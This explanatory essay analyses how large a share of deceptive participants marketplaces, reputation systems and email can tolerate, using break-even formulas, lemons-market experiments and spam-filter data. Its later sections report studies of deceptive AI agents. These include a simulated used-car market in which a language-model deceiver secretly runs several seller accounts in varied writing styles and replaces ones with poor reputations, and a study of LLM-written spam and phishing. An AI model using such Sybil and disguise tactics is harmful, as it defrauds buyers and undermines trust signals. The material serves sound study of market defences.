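# How many deceptive AI agents an open trust system can tolerate

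## What it means for a trust system to tolerate deception

An open trust system is one that almost anyone can join, and in which participants decide whom to trust by looking at signals such as ratings, search rank or a record of past dealings. Examples include online marketplaces, review sites, email, web search and the newer networks in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision) deal with one another. All of these systems let in some dishonest participants, because a system that let in none would have to check everyone before they joined and would hardly be open. How many a system can tolerate depends on what one counts, on how much a victim loses and, heavily, on whether the damage, once it starts, causes further damage.

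### A purchase from a stranger

Suppose somebody wants an old LP and finds a copy on eBay from a seller she has never heard of. She cannot inspect the record for scratches, and she has to pay before it arrives. In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, the economist Tadelis asks why anyone would trade online under such conditions, when buyer and seller may live thousands of miles apart and cannot check each other's identity in person.

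A reputation system gathers feedback on how participants behaved in the past, combines it and shows it to others. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) describes how eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale, with a running total shown beside each screen name. A buyer who will probably never deal with the same seller again can't punish him by taking her custom elsewhere, but other buyers can, because they read her feedback. This works only if identities last long enough for participants to care about their future reputations, and if people leave feedback and use it. Most eBay sales went through, although the paper remarks that such systems "shouldn't work in theory", since buyers gain nothing by leaving feedback and fear of retaliation discourages complaints.

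In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents handled both sides of each purchase. The company's model, Claude, asked 69 employees what they wanted to buy and sell, and a Claude agent then traded for each of them. The agents posted listings, negotiated in ordinary English and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking the employees for approval. The employees then met in person to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard. But they were colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially adversarial. The experiment is good evidence that agents can trade, though it provides almost no evidence about how they would fare when others lie.

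An agent dealing with strangers needs a way to pay them and a way to check whether to trust them. Payment systems have developed faster. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes x402, a protocol in which a web server answers a request with machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request without human involvement. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues that current agent systems lack any way to track trust and reputation. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would give each agent a public record of feedback, but *SoK* reports that it was still a draft with limited deployment in early 2026.

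*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine AI models, across 6,156 shopping trips, bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, though one of them, Claude Opus, never did. That percentage measures how readily agents fall for a fake, not how common fakes are.

Whoever posts such a fake may well be a deceptive agent. A deceptive agent is an automated participant, usually built on a language model, that gains by making others believe something false. An agent that only gets a fact wrong is not deceptive. A Sybil identity is one of many accounts that the same party secretly runs.

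### Three shares

"Ten percent of the system is deceptive" can mean at least three things. The supply share is the fraction of all accounts, listings, messages or pages that is deceptive. The exposure share is the deceptive fraction of what users see after filtering and ranking. The believed share is the fraction that users think is deceptive, which determines whether they take part.

An invented marketplace shows how much these measures can differ. It has 100,000 listings, of which 20,000 are deceptive, so the supply share is 20%. A filter removes 15,000 of the deceptive listings and, for simplicity, no honest ones. That leaves 5,000 deceptive listings out of 85,000, or about 6%. Search ranking favours sellers with long records, so only 20,000 of every million listing views go to deceptive listings, and the exposure share is 2%. Then a newspaper runs a story about one spectacular fraud,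 and the average user comes to think that 30% of what she sees is fake. Ranking can also push the exposure share above the supply share. If only 1% of listings were deceptive but their sellers bought the advertising slots at the top of the page, the exposure share might be 15%.

People can also underestimate how much deception there is. Chicago Booth Review's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* (2015) describes research by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found that buyers with a bad experience tend to leave eBay for good without reporting the problem, so the seller's rating stays clean and the next buyer gets no warning. Project Deal offers a faint parallel. In two trial runs of the market, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker Claude model, which got them measurably worse prices. They still rated their deals as fair as the others did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point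 scale with 4 in the middle). Nobody had cheated them, but people who do not notice a worse price may not notice a modest fraud either.

### The break-even share

When does it pay to trust a stranger? The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treats the decision as a bet. Let *P* be the chance that the other party is trustworthy, *G* the gain if he is, and *L* the loss if he is not, both measured against not dealing at all. Somebody who neither likes nor dislikes risk should then trust whenever

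*P* / (1 − *P*) > *L* / *G*.

If the buyer cannot tell one stranger from another, *P* is simply one minus the deceptive share *d*. Her expected result from a deal is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, which is positive as long as *d* stays below

*d*\* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a buyer pays 90 for something worth 100 to her. An honest seller leaves her 10 better off, and a deceptive one, who ships nothing, leaves her 90 worse off, so *d*\* is 10/100, or 10%. At a price of 50, the gain and the loss are equal and *d*\* is 50%. For a reader seeking free advice that would save her 10 if it is sound and waste 1 unit of her time if it is not, *d*\* is 10/11, or about 91%. A forum where 90% of the advice is bad can therefore still be worth visiting, but the buyer would lose money on average at either price if 90% of sellers were deceptive.

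In Coleman's own example, the tolerable share of deceivers is low. On a Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, and the manager arranged it on his word alone. Coleman doesn't say how much the bank stood to gain. If we suppose £2,000, *d*\* is just under 1%, and the bank could not have lent this way if even one caller in fifty were a fraud. But the manager was not lending to a random caller. Merchant bankers depend on information about the people they deal with, and on Coleman's account that information is valuable because it moves the estimate of *P* well away from the point where the decision could go either way.

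The rule also covers partial cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a marketplace where AI sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low, and an AI buyer's payoff is the value of what it receives minus the price. The buyer's gain from an honest sale is the high value minus the price, and its loss from a deceptive one is the price minus the low value. With invented values of 100 and 40 and a price of 90, *G* is 10, *L* is 50 and *d*\* rises to about 17%, so the market can tolerate more sellers who deliver low quality than sellers who deliver nothing.

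This calculation is weak because it holds *G* and *L* fixed, while the deceiver chooses when to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good reputation brings it more business and so raises the amount it can take by cheating once. The potential loss is then largest with the partners everyone trusts, so a *d*\* calculated from the average sale will be too high for them.

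A system usefully tolerates deception only while both the exposure share and the believed share are below *d*\*. The exposure share determines whether users gain or lose on average, and the believed share determines whether they participate. In the invented marketplace, where *d*\* is 10%, users would do well at an exposure share of 2%, but they would leave if they believed the share was 30%. If the exposure share were 15% and they believed it was 3%, they would stay and lose money.

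### Gradual decline, tipping and recovery

Users differ in what they stand to lose and in what they believe, so they leave at different levels of deception. As deception rises, the most exposed users leave first and others follow. If nothing else happens, participation declines gradually, and some users return whenever deception falls.

A tipping point is a level beyond which a small further rise sets off a large change that feeds on itself. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) traces the idea to observations of abrupt social change, though ecologists and climate scientists have since done much of the careful work on it. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it generically as a state in which a small change in conditions can greatly change the system, and adds that many definitions also require the change to be abrupt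 and hard to reverse. Feedback drives the change. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes balancing feedbacks, which hold a system where it is, from reinforcing ones, which carry it further away.

Coleman found a reinforcing feedback in trust. A bank needs its depositors' money to function, so depositors who withdraw make it a worse bank and give the rest a reason to withdraw too. The same thing happens in a marketplace when buyers leave. Honest sellers earn less and some of them close, so deceptive sellers make up a larger share of those who remain, even if no new ones arrive, and this drives off more buyers.

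This example illustrates the loop with invented numbers. A marketplace has 900 honest sellers while buyers are present, 300 of whom will stay even if the buyers leave. Buyers gain 10 from an honest sale and lose 90 to a deceptive one, so they stay while the deceptive share is below 10%, which means fewer than 100 deceptive sellers. At 101, the buyers leave and 600 honest sellers follow, raising the deceptive share from 10% to 25%. If the operator then reduces the number of deceptive sellers to 99, that does not bring the buyers back, because 99 deceptive sellers alongside 300 honest ones are still about 25% of the market. The smaller selection also reduces a buyer's gain from an honest sale to 5, which lowers *d*\* to 5/95, a little over 5%. Buyers return only when 16 or fewer deceptive sellers are left.

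This delayed recovery is called hysteresis in the technical literature. The system recovers at a lower share of deceptive agents than the share at which it failed. Rocha and colleagues cite a natural case, in which forest turns to savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna turns back to forest only at about 2,000. Nosko and Tadelis's finding suggests the same for marketplaces, where the outlook is worse because buyers who have left for good won't notice any improvement. However, the invented example holds the number of deceptive sellers fixed after the buyers have gone. Human swindlers would probably leave to find victims elsewhere, and recovery would then come sooner.

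The speed of a change also matters. Hastings and colleagues describe systems that withstand a slow change in conditions but tip under a fast change of the same size, because they have no time to adjust. A marketplace whose staff can retrain a filter in a month but not in a day would presumably behave the same way. A system may also look healthy for a while after passing its tipping point, and Hastings and colleagues point out that quick action during that time can rescue it.

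A marketplace does not have one fixed tipping point. Rocha and colleagues warn that when several forces act at once, the critical values form a line or a surface. A limit of 10%, for example, would change if the stakes or the filter changed.

### Forms of failure

A trust system has collapsed when honest participants have left or the trust signal no longer distinguishes them from dishonest ones. The first kind of collapse is better known, from George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Resnick and colleagues illustrate it with old LPs. Buyers who cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones will not pay full price, and the careful sellers will not accept less, so they gradually leave the market.

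A trust signal can stop working even if no seller joins or leaves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of sellers are deceptive, and that 95% of honest sellers but only 20% of deceptive ones have a five-star rating. A buyer who picks only five-star sellers then meets a deceptive one about 2% of the time. If the deceptive sellers rate one another until 95% of them also have five stars, she meets one 10% of the time, the same as if she picked at random.

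A system can also survive by ceasing to be open. Resnick and colleagues observe that where people can start again under a new name, everyone should distrust newcomers until they have paid an entry fee or accepted worse terms for a while. The alternative is to require real names or otherwise prevent people from using several pseudonyms. A marketplace that requires a passport and a large deposit from every seller may survive with very little fraud, but its fraud statistics will not include the honest newcomers it shuts out because they cannot afford the deposit.

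### What AI agents change

The rule for *d*\* is the same whether the swindler is a person or a program, but AI agents make swindling easier. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store this Black Friday* (2026) reports that scammers now use AI to mass-produce convincing copies of real online stores, and that shopping agents often cannot tell the difference. Gatta and colleagues point out that software can now create, operate and coordinate many accounts by itself, so a party whose agent has cheated can drop the account and come back under another.

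Agents can also sustain a fraud more easily than people can. A human fraudster has to sleep and has time for only so many victims, but Mao and colleagues note that schemes run by agents can operate continuously and adapt to a market's responses in real time. This matters especially for recovery. In the invented marketplace, buyers return only once the number of deceptive sellers falls to 16, and operators have little reason to close accounts that cost almost nothing to run just because business is slow.

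## When honest sellers leave the market

In the invented marketplace above, the buyers left first and the honest sellers followed. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a market that sellers can leave first, while buyers are still willing to pay. Its example is used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a bad one, or a "lemon", but a buyer looking at it does not. Good cars and lemons therefore have to sell at the same price, and the owners of good cars stay away for the same reason as the careful sellers of old LPs.

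### Why no price works

Nobody in Akerlof's main example has to lie. Some people own cars whose quality *x*, defined as the car's value to its owner, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Other people own no cars and value each one at 1.5*x*. Every car ought to be sold, since buyers value it 50% more than its owner does.

Suppose the price is *p*, somewhere between 0 and 2. Only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. To a buyer, the average car on offer is then worth

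1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*,

which is less than she has to pay, whatever *p* is. Above a price of 2 all the cars come onto the market, but their average worth to a buyer is only 1.5. So there is no price at which anybody buys.

Buyers who assume that all the cars are for sale will offer up to 1.5. At that price the owners of the best quarter withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth 1.125 to a buyer on average. An offer of 1.125 drives out more owners and lowers the average worth to about 0.84, and each further round cuts it by another quarter. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) explains why raising the price doesn't prevent this failure. An extra dollar attracts some better goods but raises the average worth to a buyer by only 75 cents, so a higher price never makes the goods worth what buyers pay.

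Akerlof concludes from this that the cost of dishonesty includes both the victim's loss and the value lost when honest trades no longer take place. In the example, the value lost from missing trades is half a unit for every car in the market, because the average car would have gained that much in value by changing hands.

The result depends on how much buyers value the cars and how bad the worst cars are. If buyers valued each car at twice its worth to its owner, every car would sell at a price of 2. Removing the worst third of the cars would also be enough. If an inspector removed every car worth less than two-thirds to its owner, the remaining cars would be worth 2 to a buyer on average, and all of them could sell.

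### The limit with two kinds of seller

A marketplace with deceptive agents is closer to a simpler version of the model, in which goods are either good or bad. Let *vH* and *vL* be what a good and a bad item are worth to buyers, and *rH* the lowest price an honest seller will accept. If a share *d* of the items on sale is bad and buyers can't tell which, an item picked at random is worth (1 − *d*)*vH* + *d* *vL*. A buyer who neither likes nor dislikes risk will pay that much and no more. Honest sellers stay if it is at least *rH*, that is, as long as

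*d* ≤ (*vH* − *rH*) / (*vH* − *vL*).

In an invented example, a good item is worth 10, a bad one is worth 2, and honest sellers will accept no less than 8, so the limit is 2/8, or 25%. If honest sellers would accept 4, the limit is 6/8, or 75%. Only the honest sellers' costs differ between the two cases. Both limits come from the formula for the break-even share *d*\*, using the lowest price honest sellers will take. Autor (2016), a later set of notes with the same title, gives a dollar version in which good cars are worth $20,000 to buyers, lemons are worth $10,000, and owners of good cars want at least $16,000, so the limit is 40%.

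Suppose a market at its limit has 75 honest sellers, who each want at least 8 for an item, and 25 bad ones. The average item is worth exactly 8, so everybody sells. One more bad seller raises the bad share to 25.7% and lowers the average worth to 7.94. All 75 honest sellers then leave, so the bad share jumps to 100% and the price falls to 2.

The break is this sharp only if the honest sellers have identical costs, which real sellers do not. Suppose instead that there are 100 honest sellers, whose lowest prices rise in equal steps from 4.04 to 8. These numbers are also invented, and the values to buyers are still 10 and 2.

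| Bad sellers | Honest sellers who stay | Bad share of goods on sale | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 100 | 25% | 8.0 |
| 45 | 75 | 38% | 7.0 |
| 49 | 60 | 45% | 6.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 51 | 0 | 100% | 2.0 |

No honest seller leaves until there are more than 33 bad ones. Then the honest sellers with the highest costs leave, which lowers the price and pushes out a few more, but the process stops before the market empties. At first each new bad seller drives out only one or two honest ones, but the fiftieth drives out ten, and with the fifty-first the process no longer stops at any price. An operator watching this market would see a gradual decline for a long time and might reasonably expect it to stay gradual. The market fails once half of the goods on sale are bad, but bad sellers are then only a third of everyone who would like to sell, so the tipping point depends on which share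 is measured.

Buyers' offers depend on the share of goods they believe are bad, not the true share. In the earlier example where the honest sellers all want 8, if only 10% of goods are bad but buyers believe 30% are, they offer at most 7.6 and the honest sellers leave. After that, buyers find only bad goods, so the market seems even worse than they suspected. In his 2016 notes, Autor treats the low price at which only lemons sell as a possible equilibrium at any share of lemons, even one well below 40%. That seems right only if buyers see no benefit in offering more. With 30% lemons, the average car in his example is worth $17,000 to a buyer, so someone who offered $16,500 would come out ahead if the owners of good cars heard about the offer and came back. After a collapse, those owners may no longer be checking offers, which is another reason why removing the swindlers might not revive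 the market.

### Lemons in the laboratory

In *Experimental Studies of Markets with Buyers Ignorant of Quality Before Purchase*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission, Lynch, Miller and colleagues (1986) tested the model's prediction with students and small sums of money. They ran 21 markets in which buyers and sellers sat in separate rooms and experimenters relayed bids and offers by radio. A seller could deliver up to two units a period and chose the grade of each, Regular or Super. A Super usually cost a dollar more to supply than a Regular but was worth over a dollar more to buyers, so buyers and sellers together gained the most when only Supers were traded.

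Lynch and colleagues found that when buyers did not know whom they were buying from and sellers could make no claims about grade, 384 of the 399 units sold (96%) were Regulars. When any claim about grade had to be true, 275 of 308 units (89%) were Supers. In periods when sellers could make claims and were free to lie, they sold 42 Supers, all advertised as Supers, and 61 Regulars falsely advertised as Supers. A buyer who relied on a Super label in those periods would have got a Super about 41% of the time.

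In these markets, however, quality fell because sellers switched to bad goods, not because good sellers left, as in Akerlof's model. In most of them a Super cost the seller 120 units of the experimental currency, and even a Regular sold for about 165. A seller could have delivered Supers at the price of Regulars and still made a profit, so no share of bad goods would have forced an honest seller out. (The formula gives a limit of 133%.) Sellers delivered Regulars because those cost only 20 and the buyer found out too late. The experiments are therefore good evidence that quality falls when it is hidden, but where honest sellers can switch, the limit derived above is too high, because the share of bad goods can rise.

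The same thing happened in a classroom exercise described in Holt and Sherman's *A Market for Lemons*. A class of 21 students, divided into three teams of sellers and four of buyers, traded goods of three grades. For three periods buyers could see both price and grade, and the market settled at about $5.60 on the middle grade, which gave buyers and sellers the largest combined gain. Then the teachers hid the grade. In the next period three of the four units sold were of the lowest grade, and in the period after that all four were. Two buyers paid $5.50 for goods worth $4 to them. By the formula, this market could have kept its middle-grade sellers until about 67% of goods were of the lowest grade, a share it passed in one period. The exercise adapts the design in Holt and Sherman's *Advertising and Product Quality in Posted-Offer Experiments* (1990). In that study, when sellers could advertise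 price but not quality, lemons took over in only half of the experiments.

In the 1986 markets, whether it helped for buyers to know who the seller was and remember being cheated depended on the students. Lynch and colleagues measured efficiency, the traders' total earnings as a percentage of the most they could have earned. An all-Regular market scores about 78% in the usual set-up. With sellers identified and the grade of every sale announced to everyone, a market at the California Institute of Technology averaged 93%, while those at Pasadena City College averaged 71%, no better than if every seller had delivered Regulars. Buyers were often forgiving. On 25 occasions a seller delivered a Regular at a price that guaranteed the buyer a loss, then made the very next sale at a price just as bad. In five of the twelve markets analysed for this, the price a seller could get also depended on how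 many Supers all the sellers together had delivered, so her competitors' behaviour could lower an honest seller's price. A later replication, *The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental Markets* (2022), likewise found that fixed seller identities alone did not make the market efficient.

### Why used cars still sell

Second-hand cars still sell in large numbers, which seems to contradict this account. In *The Market for Lemons*, Decker argues that people avoid the collapse only by changing their behaviour a good deal, and that this explains many familiar features of the economy.

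Used-car buyers hire mechanics, and dealers offer warranties, which move the risk of a bad car from the buyer to the seller. *Market for Lemons*, a textbook chapter, notes that these remedies cost money and takes their existence as evidence that the problem is real. This is reasonable, since people would hardly pay for inspections if they could trust the average seller. But it also means that we can learn little from a thriving market about how much deception it could withstand without such remedies.

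Repeated dealing can substitute for inspection. Akerlof cites a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who said he gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay but hesitated with people he did not know well. Brand names work similarly, since a disappointed customer can stop buying everything that carries the name. Akerlof noticed that American chain restaurants stood mostly along highways between cities, where few customers were local. Unlike locals, travelers don't know where to eat, so they are better off choosing a name they recognize.

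Inspection can even reverse the process. In his 2004 notes, Autor imagines paintings worth anywhere from nothing to $100,000 to their owners, and 50% more to buyers. If a reliable appraisal is free, the owners of the best paintings get one. Buyers then think less of the paintings without an appraisal, so the next-best owners get one too, until practically everybody has. If the appraisal costs $5,000, however, an owner gains from it only when the buyer's extra 50% exceeds the fee, which rules out paintings worth less than $10,000 to their owners. Those paintings don't sell, because buyers won't buy a painting without an appraisal. Much online trade is in things far too cheap to be worth inspecting, so a system that relies on costly checks may protect the trade in cars but lose the trade in goods like old LPs.

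### A seller with nine names

AI agents might do the mechanic's job for very little money, if they can do it well. The Lemon Market, an experiment from May 2026, put language models on both sides of a simulated used-car market, with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 steps. One deceiver secretly ran 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the seller accounts and wrote their listings in different styles, such as formal, casual and technical, so that they seemed to come from different people. It could also replace an account whose reputation fell too low. Buyers could see sellers' reputations in half of the runs. The experimenters ran each combination of settings three times, for a total of 24 runs per buyer model.

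The deceiver took less than 5% of the revenue with three fake sellers, a quarter of the total, and between 10 and 17% with nine, three-quarters of the total. With nine, it would have taken about 75% if buyers had chosen blindly among cars at similar prices, so the descriptions, prices or reputations evidently helped them avoid the fakes. Akerlof's argument depends on buyers being unable to tell good cars from bad. Revenue share may understate the harm, though, because a fake listing at $7,000 counts for much less than an honest one at $35,000, and several buyers may have bought such fakes for every one who bought the honest car.

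Bids fell from about 10 per step to about 6 as the number of fake sellers grew. Distrust is the natural explanation, but probably not the only one. The total number of sellers stayed at 12, so nine fake ones left only three honest ones, and a buyer could consider at most five listings at a time. If those five came at random from 12 sellers with one listing each, a buyer would have seen no honest seller's car about 16% of the time, so some buyers may have passed because they saw nothing worth bidding on.

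The market seems to worsen gradually as fake sellers are added, rather than reaching a tipping point. Between no fake sellers and nine, bids fell by less than half, and the deceiver's share of revenue stayed well below its share of the accounts. But the experiment could hardly have produced a tipping point of Akerlof's kind, in which each honest seller's departure raises the deceptive share and sets off the next departure, because the experimenters fixed the number of fake accounts beforehand. Four settings are also too few to rule out a sudden change between them. In the table above, the market goes from 60 honest sellers to none when two bad sellers arrive. A market of 12 is too small to test such a small change in the deceptive share, since a single seller is more than 8% of the total.

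The experimenters also tried prompting some buyers to be more suspicious. They listed the usual price range for each grade of car, warned that some sellers misrepresent quality, and told the buyers to weigh the description, the seller's reputation and their own past purchases, and to pass if nothing was good value. This improved the results, but the improvement was fragile in harder market conditions. Training worked better. The team rewarded a fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters, for detecting fake sellers, making good purchases and keeping the market as a whole healthy. As the model improved, they raised the number of fake sellers from three to about seven. The trained buyer detected 92% of the deceiver's listings, and its rate of purchases from the deceiver was 11%.

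The untrained model had already detected 88%, so training removed about a third of the misses. The trained buyer was also cautious with honest sellers, and its rate of purchases from them varied between 17 and 33%. That does little harm when one buyer in twelve behaves this way, as in the training runs. If all twelve did, honest sellers might sell so little that they had reason to leave, which the buyers' caution was meant to prevent. The experiment did not test this, or deceivers who keep adapting to the trained buyer. It does show that a market can keep trading when three-quarters of its sellers are fake, provided the buyers can tell the difference. But 75% can't be taken as the limit for a real marketplace, where the fakes may be better and the honest sellers have costs to cover.

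### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is a real market in which buyers lost the ability to tell able sellers from less able ones. Employers post small jobs on the site, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted its job. Before ChatGPT, a well-fitted proposal was a sign of an able worker, because it took time to write and able workers were more willing to spend that time. A proposal one standard deviation better than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250.

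After language models came into wide use, employers became much less willing to pay for a well-tailored proposal, and the quality of a proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored proposals tended to have taken less effort. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using the earlier data and simulated hiring without the proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Part of the reason is close to Akerlof's. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out to cheaper rivals when employers can't recognise them and choose more by price. The workers' visible records on the site help little because they account for only about 3% of the differences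 in ability.

Yet the simulated market does not collapse. Employers fill 1.5% fewer jobs, wages fall by 5%, and the total gain to both sides falls by 1%. The recorded declines are also small. The share of jobs that led to a hire was 3% lower after ChatGPT than before, and the completion rate was 1% lower, although these differences reflect everything else that changed in those years as well as the loss of the signal. In terms of the two-type limit, the lowest price able workers would accept was apparently still below what employers would pay for an average applicant, so most able workers could stay, on worse terms.

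The study does not report what share of applicants were deceptive, which would have been hard to measure. A good programmer who has a language model write her proposal is not deceiving anyone about her ability, but she makes proposals less informative, just as a bad programmer does. The site's own tool accounted for 14% of the later applications, and nobody knows how many more were written with other tools. Proposals lost most of their value as a signal, and this did not require most applicants to be dishonest.

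## Filters, and what happens when people must do the checking

Employers on Freelancer.com have to read the proposals themselves. Email users never see most of the spam (unwanted bulk email, some of it fraudulent) sent to them, because a program checks each message first and sets aside whatever looks like spam. Kaspersky, a security vendor, put spam at 44.99% of email traffic in 2025, though that figure depends on which email its own products scan. Email survives at that supply share because its exposure share is far lower.

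### What a filter adds

A filter's catch rate, *s*, is the fraction of deceptive items it blocks. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the fraction of honest items it blocks by mistake. If a share *d* of the supply is deceptive, the deceptive items that get through make up *d*(1 − *s*) of everything sent, and the honest ones make up (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*). The exposure share is therefore

*e* = *d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)].

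This is easier to handle as odds, the number of deceptive items for each honest one. A filter divides the odds by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*). Turned round, if users tolerate an exposure share of *e*\*, the supply share can rise until

*d* / (1 − *d*) = *e*\* / (1 − *e*\*) × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*).

Suppose users tolerate an exposure share of 10% and the filter blocks one honest message in a thousand. Without a filter, the supply share could also be at most 10%. A catch rate of 90% raises that limit to about 53%, a catch rate of 99% raises it to 92%, and 99.9% raises it to 99%.

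The last of these steps is as large as the one before it, though it looks small. At 92% there are about 11 deceptive messages for each honest one, and at 99% there are about 111. Each additional nine in the catch rate lets a system tolerate ten times as much spam. A filter whose catch rate slips from 99.9% to 99% lets through ten times as much spam, even though it still seems almost perfect.

The formula contains no tipping point. If spammers send twice as much, twice as much spam gets through. With a catch rate of 99.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the exposure share is 0.1% when half of all messages are spam, 0.9% at a supply share of 90%, 9% at 99% and 50% at 99.9%. The exposure share rises steeply near the end of this range because small increases in the supply share there require much more spam. To get from 90% to 99%, spammers have to send eleven times as much. The decline feeds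 on itself only if something else changes, such as honest users leaving or the filter getting worse as spam increases.

False alarms hardly affect the tolerable supply share. With a catch rate of 99%, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 10% lowers that share only from 92% to 91%. But the filter would then remove one honest message in ten, and people could no longer rely on email for a job offer or a court date. A filter can therefore keep the exposure share very low and still ruin the system, so an operator needs a separate limit on false alarms.

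### Eleven filters in May 2026

The publication Virus Bulletin regularly tests commercial email filters. Its *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports on a 16-day test in which eleven filters received the same 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters. Eight filters caught at least about 99.9% of the spam and blocked no legitimate emails. The table shows the best and worst of those eight and the two weakest filters in the test. The last two columns come from the formula.

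| Filter | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Exposure share if 45% of email is spam | Highest supply share for 10% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.988% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Bluepex | 99.898% | 0% | 0.08% | 99.1% |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 0.17% | 5.5% | 61% |
| Rspamd (open source) | 68.013% | 3.31% | 21% | 25% |

Two people could thus receive the same mail, and one would find a spam message in every ten thousand while the other found one in every five. The amount of spam that email can tolerate depends on whose filter is in use.

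The published results probably overstate somewhat how well the industry's filters work. Makers could keep their results private, and half of the products in the test were private entries. The sample of 1,177 legitimate emails is also too small to show that a filter never blocks legitimate email, since a filter that wrongly blocked one in 400 would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of them. The spam came from three organisations that collect it in bulk, and their collections would seldom include a fraud written for one particular accountant.

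### How email stayed usable

Spam has made up a larger share of email than the 45% Kaspersky reported for 2025. Around 2010, roughly nine messages in ten were spam, or nine for each honest one, compared with about 0.8 in 2025. Different companies measured the two figures, so the comparison is rough. People complained about spam in 2010, but they kept using email.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Other people therefore lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue. If anything, this ratio is too low, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. Rao and Reiley add that the cost would have been much higher if firms had not invested in filtering. An exposure share doesn't measure this expense, so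 a system can show its users almost no deception and still spend a great deal to keep it out.

Filtering also raises the spammer's costs. If a filter catches 99.9% of spam, the spammer must send an average of a thousand messages to deliver one. That matters little while messages are nearly free, but the filter multiplies any small cost per message, such as the price of a fresh account, by a thousand.

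Filters learn partly from their users, who mark messages as spam or "not spam". Rao and Reiley describe how spammers exploited this by voting "not spam" on their own messages from accounts they controlled. The more accounts spammers hold, the worse the filter's training data becomes and the more spam gets through, a feedback loop that the formula leaves out. A provider can break the loop by giving less weight to voters who keep disagreeing with everybody else, as long as honest voters outnumber the false ones.

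This favours large providers, which see the same message arrive in many mailboxes and have many honest voters to learn from. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in late 2024, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Its users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year before, even though traffic surged. The system is still open in the sense that anyone can send an email to anyone. But a few companies now decide what arrives, and anyone who runs a small mail server depends on their filters to let messages through.

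Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail catches more than 99.9% of spam and blocks nearly 10 million messages a minute. These figures imply that at most about 14 million spam messages a day get through, or one per user every six months, which would surprise many Gmail users. The true catch rate is probably lower, because a provider can count the spam it blocks but learns about the spam it misses mainly from users who report it.

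### Spam written by language models

Language models let a spammer write fluent messages in any number of versions. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected, to estimate how many came from language models. Nobody can say for certain whether a given email did. But emails from before the release of ChatGPT almost certainly did not, so the team used them to measure how often its detection methods raised a false alarm. By a conservative estimate, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025 and about 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

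Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) gives a different count. The training company Hoxhunt judged that AI generated less than 5% of the phishing attacks it observed for most of 2025, followed by a fourteenfold increase late in the year. Both counts may be right, because Barracuda counted spam, while Hoxhunt counted phishing, which is email that tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money.

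Neither figure measures how much email is deceptive. Spammers who switch to a language model raise the supply share only if they also send more. The switch also affects the limit if it lowers the catch rate, but Barracuda's emails cannot show whether it does, because Barracuda had caught all of them. According to Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, lead author Hao expects better writing to make spam harder to detect. His co-author Asaf Cidon is less worried, and thinks effective countermeasures exist as long as the messages remain plain text. Both agree that attackers have mostly used AI to refine familiar tricks.

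*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* describes a small experiment in which researchers wrote 63 phishing emails with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and sent them to accounts at three large providers. According to Teesside University, Yahoo blocked 90% of the emails, but Gmail blocked only 14% and Outlook 4%, rates too low for a filter to be much use.

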